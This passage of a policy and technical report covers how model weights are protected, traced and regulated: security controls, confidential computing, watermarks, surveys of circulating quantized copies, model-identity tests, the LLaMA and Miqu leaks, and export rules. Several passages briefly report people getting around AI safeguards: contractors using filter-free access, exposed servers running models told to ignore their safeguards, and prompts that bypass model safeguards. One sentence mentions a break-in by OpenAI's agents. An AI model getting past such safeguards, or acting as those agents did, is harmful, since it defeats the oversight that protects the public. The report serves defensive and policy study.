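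Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls are closest to RAND's third level. For example, two people have to authorize access to the weights, and company computers run only approved programs. Anthropic had also introduced what it called preliminary egress limits, but gave no figure for them. Its systems look for unusual outflow and can block it. The company expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult for attackers to get the weights out before being noticed, even after breaking deep into its systems.

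According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic had built prototypes of isolated computing environments by October 2026. It used them mainly to test how much isolation would slow its work, and they lacked the physical security that real ones would need. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but it now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. A broader program to harden its internal systems is due in July 2027. Anthropic says it cannot promise a particular level of protection against future attackers.

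Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, mainly to reveal whether someone has altered or replaced a model. The company now signs all model output that passes between its internal systems. Researchers have proposed checks like the prototype's to guard against theft, since they would flag outgoing data that the model had not produced.

These measures keep the weights secret, but an intruder can gain access to a model without stealing its weights. In early 2026 a few contractors used a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's service, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks the key also gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic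 closed the gap the day it found out.

### Encrypted weights

Developers often run their models in other companies' data centers, where the host's staff can reach the machines. Confidential computing is meant to let a developer use such a machine without trusting the people who run it. It protects the weights in four steps:

1. Storage: The developer encrypts the weight file, quantized or not, and keeps the key on a separate server. Anyone who copies the file from a disk or a backup gets only unreadable data.
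2. Attestation: When the host's machine starts, its processor computes hashes of the software it loads and signs them with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The GPU supplies a similar signed statement about itself.
3. Key release: The developer's key server checks the signatures and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only this machine can read.
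4. Decryption: The approved program decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection. The GPU then computes with ordinary, readable numbers, but in memory that the host's operating system and administrators cannot access.

This stops a thief who steals the disks, a host's administrator who tries to copy the weights from memory, and anyone who tries to load the encrypted file on an unapproved machine. It doesn't stop an attacker who finds a flaw in the approved program, because that program handles the readable weights, or an insider who can add software to the approved list.

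Confidential computing makes theft harder for a host's staff, but the data center still needs guards and locks. Someone who can attach equipment to a running server may be able to read or alter the signals between its chips, and chip makers generally do not promise protection against this. The worst case is theft of a chip's secret signing key, which would let the thief forge the attestation and obtain the key to the weights from the developer's server.

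Confidential computing also ties the model to certain hardware. NVIDIA introduced the feature for GPUs with the H100, and older chips and gaming cards generally lack it. A developer that requires attestation can use only machines that support it, and has to approve each new version of the software. A thief with a decrypted copy can run it without these restrictions, because the weights are plain numbers that contain no reference to the key or the key server.

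Outsiders cannot easily tell how widely developers use confidential computing. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in February 2026 the company considered studying whether it could adopt the technique for all its work on models, from research to deployment. This study was not one of the two projects the company chose in April.

### Changing and marking the weights

Brown and colleagues assume the attacker can already read the decrypted weights, and test three ways a developer could prepare the weights for that case.

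The first is to make them harder to compress. This is the experiment that reduced the correlation between rows, by adding a penalty to the model's training:

penalty = sum of Σ_ij² over all pairs of different rows i and j

where Σ_ij is the covariance between the two rows. After 100 million tokens of training, the weights needed 3 to 10% more space for the same error. A theft that takes 14 days would take about 16 at most.

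The second defense changes the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model computes. A model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, multiply the results of two matrices, W_Q and W_K. If the developer changes one matrix and makes the opposite change to the other, the product stays the same, just as 3 × 4 and 6 × 2 are both 12:

(O⁻ᵀ W_Q)ᵀ (O W_K) = W_Qᵀ W_K

Here O is any invertible matrix. An attacker who copies the model piece by piece over several weeks would then end up with pieces that don't fit together. But Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could convert the pieces back to a common form. In their test with one layer of a small model, a few dozen training steps made it useful again. Restoring all the layers at once was much harder, so the defense may still slow an attacker down. They conclude that the defense is not enough on its own.

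They recommend the third, a forensic watermark, which hides a message in the weights. Each server's copy has its own 128-bit message that records where and when the developer made the copy. If the copy turns up elsewhere, the developer can read the message and learn which machine it came from. That helps to find the breach and gives the developer evidence for a lawsuit.

To hide one bit, the developer picks a large number of weights and a secret pattern of plus and minus signs, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction of its sign (or in the opposite direction, if the bit is 0). To read the bit, the developer multiplies each weight by its sign and adds up the results. Suppose there are a million weights with a standard deviation of 1. Without a mark, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 1,000 in either direction. A shift of only 0.006 per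 weight adds 6,000, which stands out. Many patterns can overlap in the same weights, and an error-correcting code corrects a few misread bits.

Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on an A100. Brown and colleagues then trained the model on 1.2 million tokens, which changed fewer than 3% of the hidden bits. The code still recovered the whole message.

Ordinary quantization would probably leave such a mark readable. Most of the shifts are too small to change a weight's 4-bit code, but some weights lie so close to a boundary between codes that a small shift moves them across it. Across a million weights, these changes add up to about the same total as the original shifts. By contrast, merging an adapter into an already quantized model rounds small shifts away, because every weight starts exactly on an allowed value.

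It is less certain whether the watermark would survive the kind of theft that Brown and colleagues warn about. The watermark study reports no test after compression, and Brown and colleagues needed about 800 times as much training to repair their smaller model as the watermark was tested against. Deliberate attempts to remove the watermark were not tested either. Only one layer was marked, on the assumption that others would behave similarly.

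Even a mark that survives all this cannot keep a stolen model from running. The developer also needs the suspected copy's weights to read the mark, and may never get them if the thief keeps the file private or offers the model only as a service. If the thief publishes the file, the developer can get the weights but has already lost control of the model.

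## Surveys of copies in circulation, and tests that identify them

Tracking where a released or stolen model runs requires finding copies and then identifying them. Surveys of download sites and scans of the internet give a rough idea of how many copies exist and in what form. Researchers identify a particular copy by comparing its file or its answers with those of a known model.

### Models on Hugging Face

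*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and builds family trees from the tags in which uploaders declare what their model is based on. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 declared descendants. Eighteen came directly from it, 13 as quantized copies and five as fine-tuned versions. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own. Quantized copies rarely have any, probably because people who want to change a model usually start from the 16-bit version and quantize the result.

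The trees leave out any relationship the uploader did not declare, and the declared information isn't always reliable. In 15% of cases, the derivative had a different license from its parent. Most of these changes went from restrictive licenses to more permissive ones, which the original terms may not have allowed.

Hugging Face has no single marker for quantized models, so *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models, searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit" and excluded words like "unquantized". In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used trained annotators to classify 2,875 heavily downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads. Quantized models' share of these downloads rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in the first eight months of 2025. Text-generation models made up only a fifth of the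 2025 downloads, so the quantized share among language models is probably higher.

Many people get model files from someone other than the developer. Three groups that repackage models for easier use (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. If a developer deletes its own page, these groups' copies stay online.

Most downloads are of models that hardly need quantizing. The median downloaded model grew only from 326 million weights in 2023 to 406 million in 2025. At 16 bits, 406 million weights take up 0.8 GB, which fits on almost any computer. The average grew from 827 million to 20.8 billion because a few very large models raised it.

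Download counts can overstate or understate use. Automatic processes inflate them. The serving program vLLM, for instance, downloads an old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers run their tests. Longpre and colleagues reduced this inflation by counting one download per user per day and dropping models with fewer than 200 downloads. In some analyses they also ignored models more than a year old. Counts can also be too low because, as *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out, a company can download a model once and run it on its own machines from then on. Hugging Face's figures also omit downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope.

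*The ATOM Report* nevertheless finds that downloads correlate strongly with the available data on use. Downloads are therefore a reasonable guide to which models are gaining popularity, though not to how many copies are running.

### Servers open to the internet

A scan can find running copies directly, if their owners have left them open. Ollama, a free program for running GGUF models on one's own computer, normally accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Security researchers at SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys spent 293 days looking for such open machines. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

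Far fewer machines were reachable at any one time. Of all the machines found, 36% appeared in the scan only once, while 13% accounted for 76% of observations. About 5,000 capable machines were online 87% of the time on average. Some that appeared only briefly may be duplicates, because home internet connections often change address.

The scan gives the best direct evidence of how common quantization is. The 4-bit format Q4_K_M appeared on 48% of the machines. Four-bit formats made up 72% of all formats observed, compared with 19% for 16-bit formats. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion weights, which take up about 5 to 9 GB in Q4_K_M and fit on an ordinary gaming card. SentinelLABS attributes these choices to limited hardware, though many users may take the version Ollama offers by default.

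Finding a machine does not always identify its owner. Between 16 and 19% of the results, depending on the method of classification, had no usable label for network type. More than half of the machines were on the networks of telecom companies, which include home internet providers. A cloud company can shut down a customer's server, but there may be no one who can do the same to a computer in someone's home. On at least 201 machines, the model had standard instructions to ignore its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the scan could read the instructions on only some machines.

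The scan covered only Ollama, so it missed machines that use other software. It also missed everything behind a firewall, including most home computers and company networks. Gpt-oss-120b is downloaded millions of times each month, so even if most of those downloads are repeats or automatic, the exposed machines are probably a small part of the total. The scan also relied on the information each server returned, and an owner can rename a model.

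### Comparing files

The simplest way to recognize a file is by its hash, which changes if any byte does. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found 738 cases of different publishers offering the same model in the same nominal format. In 724 of these (98.1%), the publishers had no identical files in common. A list of forbidden hashes would therefore need a new entry for almost every publisher, and anyone could avoid a match by editing one line of metadata.

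Comparing smaller pieces works better. Wang and Buyya divided 42 pairs of such files into pieces of about 1 MB. In 19 pairs, at least 90% of the pieces were identical, so hashing the pieces would show that the files were related. In the other 23 pairs, where the publishers had used different calibration, no more than 42% of the pieces matched. Even so, in a typical pair from this group, 81% of the comparable bytes were the same and only 5.8% of the bits differed, compared with nearly half for two unrelated files. Wang and Buyya use these similarities to shorten downloads, but an investigator could use them to recognize a model.

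If two files use different formats, an investigator can dequantize both and compare the weights. For weights a and b that average zero, the usual measure is

correlation = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

The correlation between two models' weights is 1 if the weights are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In a matrix of 17 million weights, chance typically produces a correlation of 0.00024. Rounding to Q4_0 adds an error of about 0.9% of the variance, which would leave a correlation above 0.99 with the original. Even an error of 25% of the variance, the theoretical minimum at one bit per weight, would leave about 0.87. Ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so this comparison should still work after both quantization and further training.

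A test that correlates weights would fail if someone deliberately disguised the copy, for example by shuffling the neurons in each layer, which reduces the correlation to almost nothing. The investigator would then have to match up the neurons before comparing the weights. Brown and colleagues' work on a related disguise suggests that this matching is hard for a whole model.

Some researchers try to establish whether a model belongs to a family and where it fits within it. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) compares models with their parents, grandparents, great-grandparents and unrelated models. The language models it tests descend from Qwen2.5-1.5B through instruction training, merging or adapters. They all came from Hugging Face, so the test does not cover private copies that someone has altered to hide their origin.

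### Why a signature does not cover the quantized file

A developer can help users recognize genuine weights by signing them. It hashes its files and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the files came from the developer and have not changed. NVIDIA, for example, signs all the models it publishes in its own catalog.

Most people who run models at home use a file that someone else quantized. Quantization changes the bytes, so the developer's signature no longer applies. The person who made the smaller file can sign it, but that signature only proves who made it, not that it is a faithful copy of the developer's weights. To check that, someone has to repeat the quantization and get the same file.

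Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether this is possible for the files people actually use. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For one file from each, they looked for four things:

- the original high-precision weights
- the version of the program that quantized them
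- the importance matrix, if the publisher used one
- the computer and compiler settings used to build the program

None of the 198 repositories provided all four. GGUF has no field for the computer and compiler settings, and none of the publishers' descriptions gave them in full. Nineteen descriptions named the version of llama.cpp. The original weights and any importance matrix were available for 148 of the files, or for 111 if the publisher's own repository had to contain the high-precision version. The 148 is an upper limit, because for some fine-tuned models the only public original was the model before fine-tuning.

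A score of zero means that the publishers did not record enough information, but rebuilding their files may still be possible. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose publisher discloses an unusual amount of information. The table shows how many of each file's matrices matched exactly. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors, and arm64 processors include Apple's.

| Model and format | Matrices in file | Published information only, x86 | With undisclosed settings, x86 | With undisclosed settings, arm64 |
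|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | at most 170 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

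With the published information alone, one file matched completely. Adding two settings the publisher had not described raised the number to seven of eight on x86 and five of eight on arm64.

One of these settings is the exact mixture of number formats. The publisher had labeled the files "Q4_K_M" but stored some matrices with more bits than llama.cpp's standard mixture does. Liu and Tsai could read the actual formats from the finished file, which let them rebuild all 23 published versions of the smallest model on x86, whereas they could rebuild none without this information.

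The other setting determines whether the compiler combines a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. This tiny difference can make the program choose a different scale for a block and so change the block's codes.

The remaining mismatches had different causes. An older version of llama.cpp had produced the 7-billion-weight Q4_K_M file, and that version adapts its code to the processor it is built on. Liu and Tsai tried six set-ups, but none reproduced the file. The two Q8_0 files that failed on arm64 each differed in one matrix, where blocks of zeros had different codes but the same values.

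The importance matrix has to come from the publisher as well. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text with the same version of the software. None of its 186 entries exactly matched the publisher's, although the typical difference was about 0.005%. Using the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the 335 matrices in the quantized file.

### Making quantized files verifiable

Turning off the combined operation would remove much of the problem. Liu and Tsai quantized one model in four formats on an Apple computer and an x86 machine. With the usual settings, three of the four files differed between the machines, but all four matched across machines when the operation was turned off. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is within the margin of error. They measured perplexity for only one model and format. A proposal to turn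 the operation off by default in llama.cpp was still undecided in September 2026.

Publishers could then sign a list of everything that went into a file: the hashes of the original weights and the importance matrix, the mixture of formats, and the software version and settings. Independent groups could rebuild the file and post their results in a public log, so ordinary users would not have to repeat the work. Volunteers already check other software this way and can reproduce more than 96% of the packages in a recent version of Debian Linux.

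An exact match matters because tampering can look like ordinary rounding differences. If the checker does not know how the publisher built the program, someone could change up to about 0.2% of the 4-bit codes by one step each without being detected, which is about two million changes in a model with 1.5 billion weights. These changes were random, but a small targeted change also passed Liu and Tsai's statistical checks and altered the model's answers to two of three test prompts.

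Checking only a sample of the file is not a good substitute. If m of N blocks are altered and the checker examines k of them at random, then

chance of finding an altered block ≈ 1 − e^(−km/N)

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 blocks are altered, a checker would have to check about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one is altered, the checker would have to rebuild almost the whole file for the same chance of finding it.

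Rebuilding verifies only the quantization. If someone designed the original weights to misbehave once quantized, an honest rebuild will reproduce the misbehavior. Rebuilding is also more useful for verifying cooperative publishers than for tracing hidden copies. A developer could compute in advance the hashes of common versions quantized with standard settings, but anyone who chose unusual settings would produce a file whose hash matches none of them.

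### Testing a service by its answers

A company that offers a model online usually doesn't let customers see the model's weights. It may have quantized the model to save money, fine-tuned it or replaced it with a cheaper one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect such changes from the answers alone.

The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, collects several answers to each, and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test compares the average number of matches within each set of answers with the average between the sets:

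distance = matches within trusted set + matches within service's set − 2 × matches between sets

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, but an answer from the trusted copy and one from the service agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. It would be close to zero if both sources were the same model. The tester can judge whether 6 could be due to chance by randomly shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recomputing the distance each time.

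Gao and colleagues set the test's false-alarm rate at 5%. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, it detected a median of 77.4% of altered models, which were quantized or had a hidden statistical mark in the text they generated. It was much weaker at distinguishing FP16 from full precision. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the model was fine-tuned on code and tested with Wikipedia passages.

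Replacing one model with another was usually easy to detect. When Gao and colleagues compared characters instead of tokens, to include models with different vocabularies, the test detected every replacement outside the Llama family. But when the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 replaced the 70-billion-weight one, the test detected it only 75% of the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Llama models, spending less than a dollar on each test. Eleven services gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance alone would produce only one or two such results. Some services differed from the original more than a different model would have. The test does not identify the cause, which could be quantization, fine-tuning or a mistake in how the service picks tokens.

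The same method works for closed models if the tester uses the official service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The paper also used LLMmap, which identifies models from characteristic patterns in their answers. Both methods indicated that one provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's. A service that passes such a test may still not always use the genuine model, because the result covers only the questions asked. It could, for instance, use the genuine model for some customers and a cheaper one for others.

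A test that detects quantization is useful for checking a supplier but less suitable for tracing copies, because it would usually count a quantized copy of a stolen model as different from the original. An investigator would need to know whether the two models are related, even if they are not identical. When Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 models, those from the same family tended to be closer to each other than models of similar size from different families. Closeness suggests shared ancestry but does not prove it, since a model trained to imitate another's answers might also seem close to it.

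### Checking the computation itself

A tester who has the reference weights can get more information from each token by running the service's answer through the reference model and recording the probability it gives to every token. This takes only one pass through the text. The tester also doesn't have to generate a new answer, which would often differ on a different GPU.

If a text came from either the original model or a known 4-bit copy, the tester can run both and see which gives the text a higher probability. For answers from the original, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities grows on average by the KL divergence with each token. The KL divergence was 0.014 to 0.020 for the 4-bit versions that Helcig and colleagues tested. After 1,000 tokens, the logarithm would typically reach 14 to 20, or odds of more than a million to one. Gao and colleagues' test needs 250 answers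 of up to 50 tokens, or as many as 12,500 tokens, to provide much weaker evidence. The 1,000-token estimate assumes that the tester knows the full prompt and the sampling settings, which many services don't disclose.

If the operator cooperates, the tester can also check numbers from inside the model. In TOPLOC, a 2025 method that Liu and Tsai cite, the operator supplies a compact code computed from the model's intermediate results. The code is meant to reveal a change to the model, its precision or the prompt. Unlike an ordinary hash, it stays similar when the underlying numbers change slightly, so it can tolerate some rounding differences. Other researchers repeat the entire computation and require every bit to match, which takes much closer control of the hardware and software.

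These checks all show whether a particular answer came from the expected model, but they cannot rule out that the operator is running another copy elsewhere.

### What each method needs

Comparing answers needs the least access, since any customer can query a service, but it gives the weakest evidence of where a model came from. Comparing weight files is much more reliable, though few services would hand them over. Checks inside the model require the operator's help, which someone running a stolen copy has no reason to give.

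| Method | Access needed | If the copy is quantized | If the copy is fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Ability to query the model, plus reference answers | Usually counts as different | Often counts as different |
| Hash | The file | No match, unless this version is listed | No match, unless this version is listed |
| Comparing weights | The file and reference weights | Should still recognize it | Should still recognize it, unless someone disguised the weights |
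| Rebuilding | The file, its source and all settings | Can verify it exactly | Needs the fine-tuned source |
| Checking intermediate results | The operator's cooperation and reference weights | Counts as different | Counts as different |

Reading a forensic watermark also requires access to the suspected weights. None of these methods can find a copy on a computer that nobody else can reach. An investigator would first need other evidence, such as a witness or a seized machine.

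## Cases and legal rules: what happened when owners and governments tried to restrict a model

Meta and Mistral each lost control of a model after giving its weights to outsiders. Anthropic runs its Claude models as a hosted service, and when the US government ordered it to restrict two of them in June 2026, it switched both off for every customer the same day. Export controls and AI laws are meant to give governments some similar power over models and the chips that run them. Most of these rules are based on counts of computing operations, which quantization does not change.

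### Two leaks

Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the forum 4chan. Together the four models took up about 235 GB at 16 bits. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete the files from the computers of people who had already downloaded them and were sharing them.

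Quantization made the leaked files useful to many more people. In March Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop from a 4-bit file of about 4 GB. In May QLoRA made it possible to fine-tune the largest LLaMA model on a single GPU. Meta's license still barred commercial use, which probably mattered to established companies but not to anonymous hobbyists. In July Meta released Llama 2 under a license that let most companies use it commercially.

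In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a leaked Mistral model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. The leak included only quantized files, in GGUF format at roughly two, four and five bits per weight. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model, built by further training Llama 2. He asked the uploader to credit Mistral and did not insist on removal.

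Another user soon dequantized the five-bit file and published the result at 16 bits, in a form that ordinary programs for merging and fine-tuning models could read. Hobbyists combined it with other descendants of Llama 2 and published the results under names such as Midnight Miqu. Mistral had kept its own 16-bit weights secret, but this gave it very little protection. The watermark may have helped the company trace the leak.

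Both companies had given the weights to people outside, so the leaks required no break-in, and limits on outgoing data at the companies' own servers would not have prevented them.

### A hosted model switched off and on again

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive covering two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

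The US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after Amazon and other companies warned that users could get around the models' safeguards with prompts, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In late June, about 100 US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. It had added a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to block attempts to use the models for hacking, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026).

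Anthropic could do all of this because it controlled the servers. But the recall also meant that customers whom nobody suspected of misuse lost both models for almost three weeks. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation and advises AI developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

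The following month, Hugging Face benefited from having a model that no outside company could switch off or filter. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the company ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware after closed models had refused to help investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, and says the work took hours when it would usually take days. The stolen credentials and attack code in those records never left the company's machines.

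### A rule that counted training operations

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, tried to regulate weights directly in January 2025. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled goods. The entry required a license to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS planned to refuse most applications, though companies from 18 allied countries could receive weights without a license if they met security conditions.

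For a simple network, the rule gives a formula for the number of operations:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training examples

For each token, training a language model takes about six operations per weight used, two to run the network (one multiplication and one addition) and about four to calculate the corrections. A trillion-weight model that uses all its weights for every token would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind DeepSeek-R1, uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the threshold. Training the largest LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens comes to less than 1%.

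The threshold did not depend on precision or file size. An operation counted once whether it used 16-bit or 4-bit numbers, and rounding the finished weights does not reduce the number of operations used to train them. A 4-bit copy of a covered model would presumably have needed the same license as the original. BIS also addressed small models trained to imitate a large closed one. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished text from a single closed model, the closed model's training operations counted too.

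The rule, however, exempted published weights and almost all models derived from them. A modified version stayed exempt unless its further training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or a higher limit in some cases. Reaching 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations with a 70-billion-weight model would take about 60 trillion tokens, four times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that much computation.

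BIS restricted closed weights because anyone can copy weights with ordinary computers, and after a single leak it would be hard to stop them from spreading. It exempted open weights because it knew of no open model above the threshold at the time, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the moment. Its examples of who benefits included small companies that build translation programs and researchers who study safety. BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, because nobody would have a reason to steal them.

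The rule was never tested, because BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce it, just before companies had to comply, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In November 2026 BIS rescinded most of it, including entry 4E091, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). US export rules therefore no longer have a standing entry for the weights of advanced models. The government can still act against particular models, as it did in June. That order also restricted access to hosted models, which the Diffusion Rule had not done.

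### A rule that counts chips

The rule that replaced it took effect on November 19, 2026, and concerns rented computing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies then appeared free to rent time on the same chips in other countries, and data centers for this purpose opened in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to keep companies from using such rentals to get around the restrictions.

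Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Restricted companies are those with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The threshold applies to the combined access of all restricted companies using a data center, or using several data centers that share their work as a single system.

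If a data center starts serving restricted companies above the threshold years after the original sale, the rule requires it to get a new authorization for chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters have to find out who the data center's customers are and who owns those customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that this can include a customer's customers, for instance when an unrestricted company rents the chips to provide AI models to a Chinese one. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports them.

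BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the agency used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed one, but the bill has not become law. BIS now maintains that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023, when it began restricting chips exported "for" Chinese companies, and it has told those responsible to report themselves.

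### What 12 million TPP means

TPP measures a chip's arithmetic speed, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and multiplying 990 by the bit length gives 15,840. At 8 bits it performs about twice as many operations, so the result is the same (1,980 × 8 = 15,840). BIS uses the highest result for any bit length and ignores the doubled speeds that vendors advertise for matrices with many zeros.

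TPP is roughly neutral to precision because halving the bits usually doubles the speed. If a chip instead tripled its speed when going from 8 to 4 bits, its TPP would be 1.5 times as high at 4 bits. Running a quantized model on a chip doesn't change the chip's TPP, which depends only on the hardware.

Dividing 12 million by 15,840 gives about 758 H100s, or 94 complete servers with eight GPUs each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750. For other chips, the most that a data center could offer restricted customers without a license would be:

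| GPU | TPP | GPUs within the threshold | Their total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 192 TB |
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,840 | 757 | 61 TB |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,840 | 757 | 107 TB |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 64 TB |
| AMD MI300X | 20,912 | 573 | 110 TB |

The last column shows a weakness of TPP as a measure of what people can run. TPP includes neither memory capacity nor memory bandwidth, which matter most when a single user runs a model. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, although the H200 has 76% more memory. The older A100s provide the most total memory within the threshold, but that takes more than three times as many chips.

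The threshold is also far above what one copy of a model requires. These figures use the earlier estimates of the memory each task needs:

| Task | H100s | TPP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b with QLoRA | 1 | 15,840 | 0.1% |
| Running a trillion-weight model at 4.5 bits | 8 | 126,720 | 1.1% |
| Running the same model at 16 bits | 25 | 396,000 | 3.3% |
| Full training of a trillion-weight model, by memory alone | 200 | 3,168,000 | 26% |

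Even at 16 bits, a restricted company could run 30 copies of the trillion-weight model without passing the threshold. Quantization raises the number to 94. A thief who compressed the weights so heavily that they needed repair training could also do that training below the threshold, if 200 GPUs were enough.

The threshold does constrain training from scratch. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed. The same training would take about five months on 757 GPUs. At that pace, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than twelve years. A company could rent chips in several places, but GPUs that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, so the data centers would probably count as linked. Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so a company could spread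 them over unconnected data centers.

Another US rule takes bandwidth into account. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell some advanced chips to China case by case, after previously refusing nearly all of them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, but the B200 does not. A Chinese company with a license for a single server of eight H200s would have 1,128 GB of memory, twice what the trillion-weight model takes up at 4.5 bits per weight.

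### European and state rules

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them. The Act does not settle when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third as much computing power as the original training. If the original figure is unknown, the Commission uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. For the most capable models, that threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

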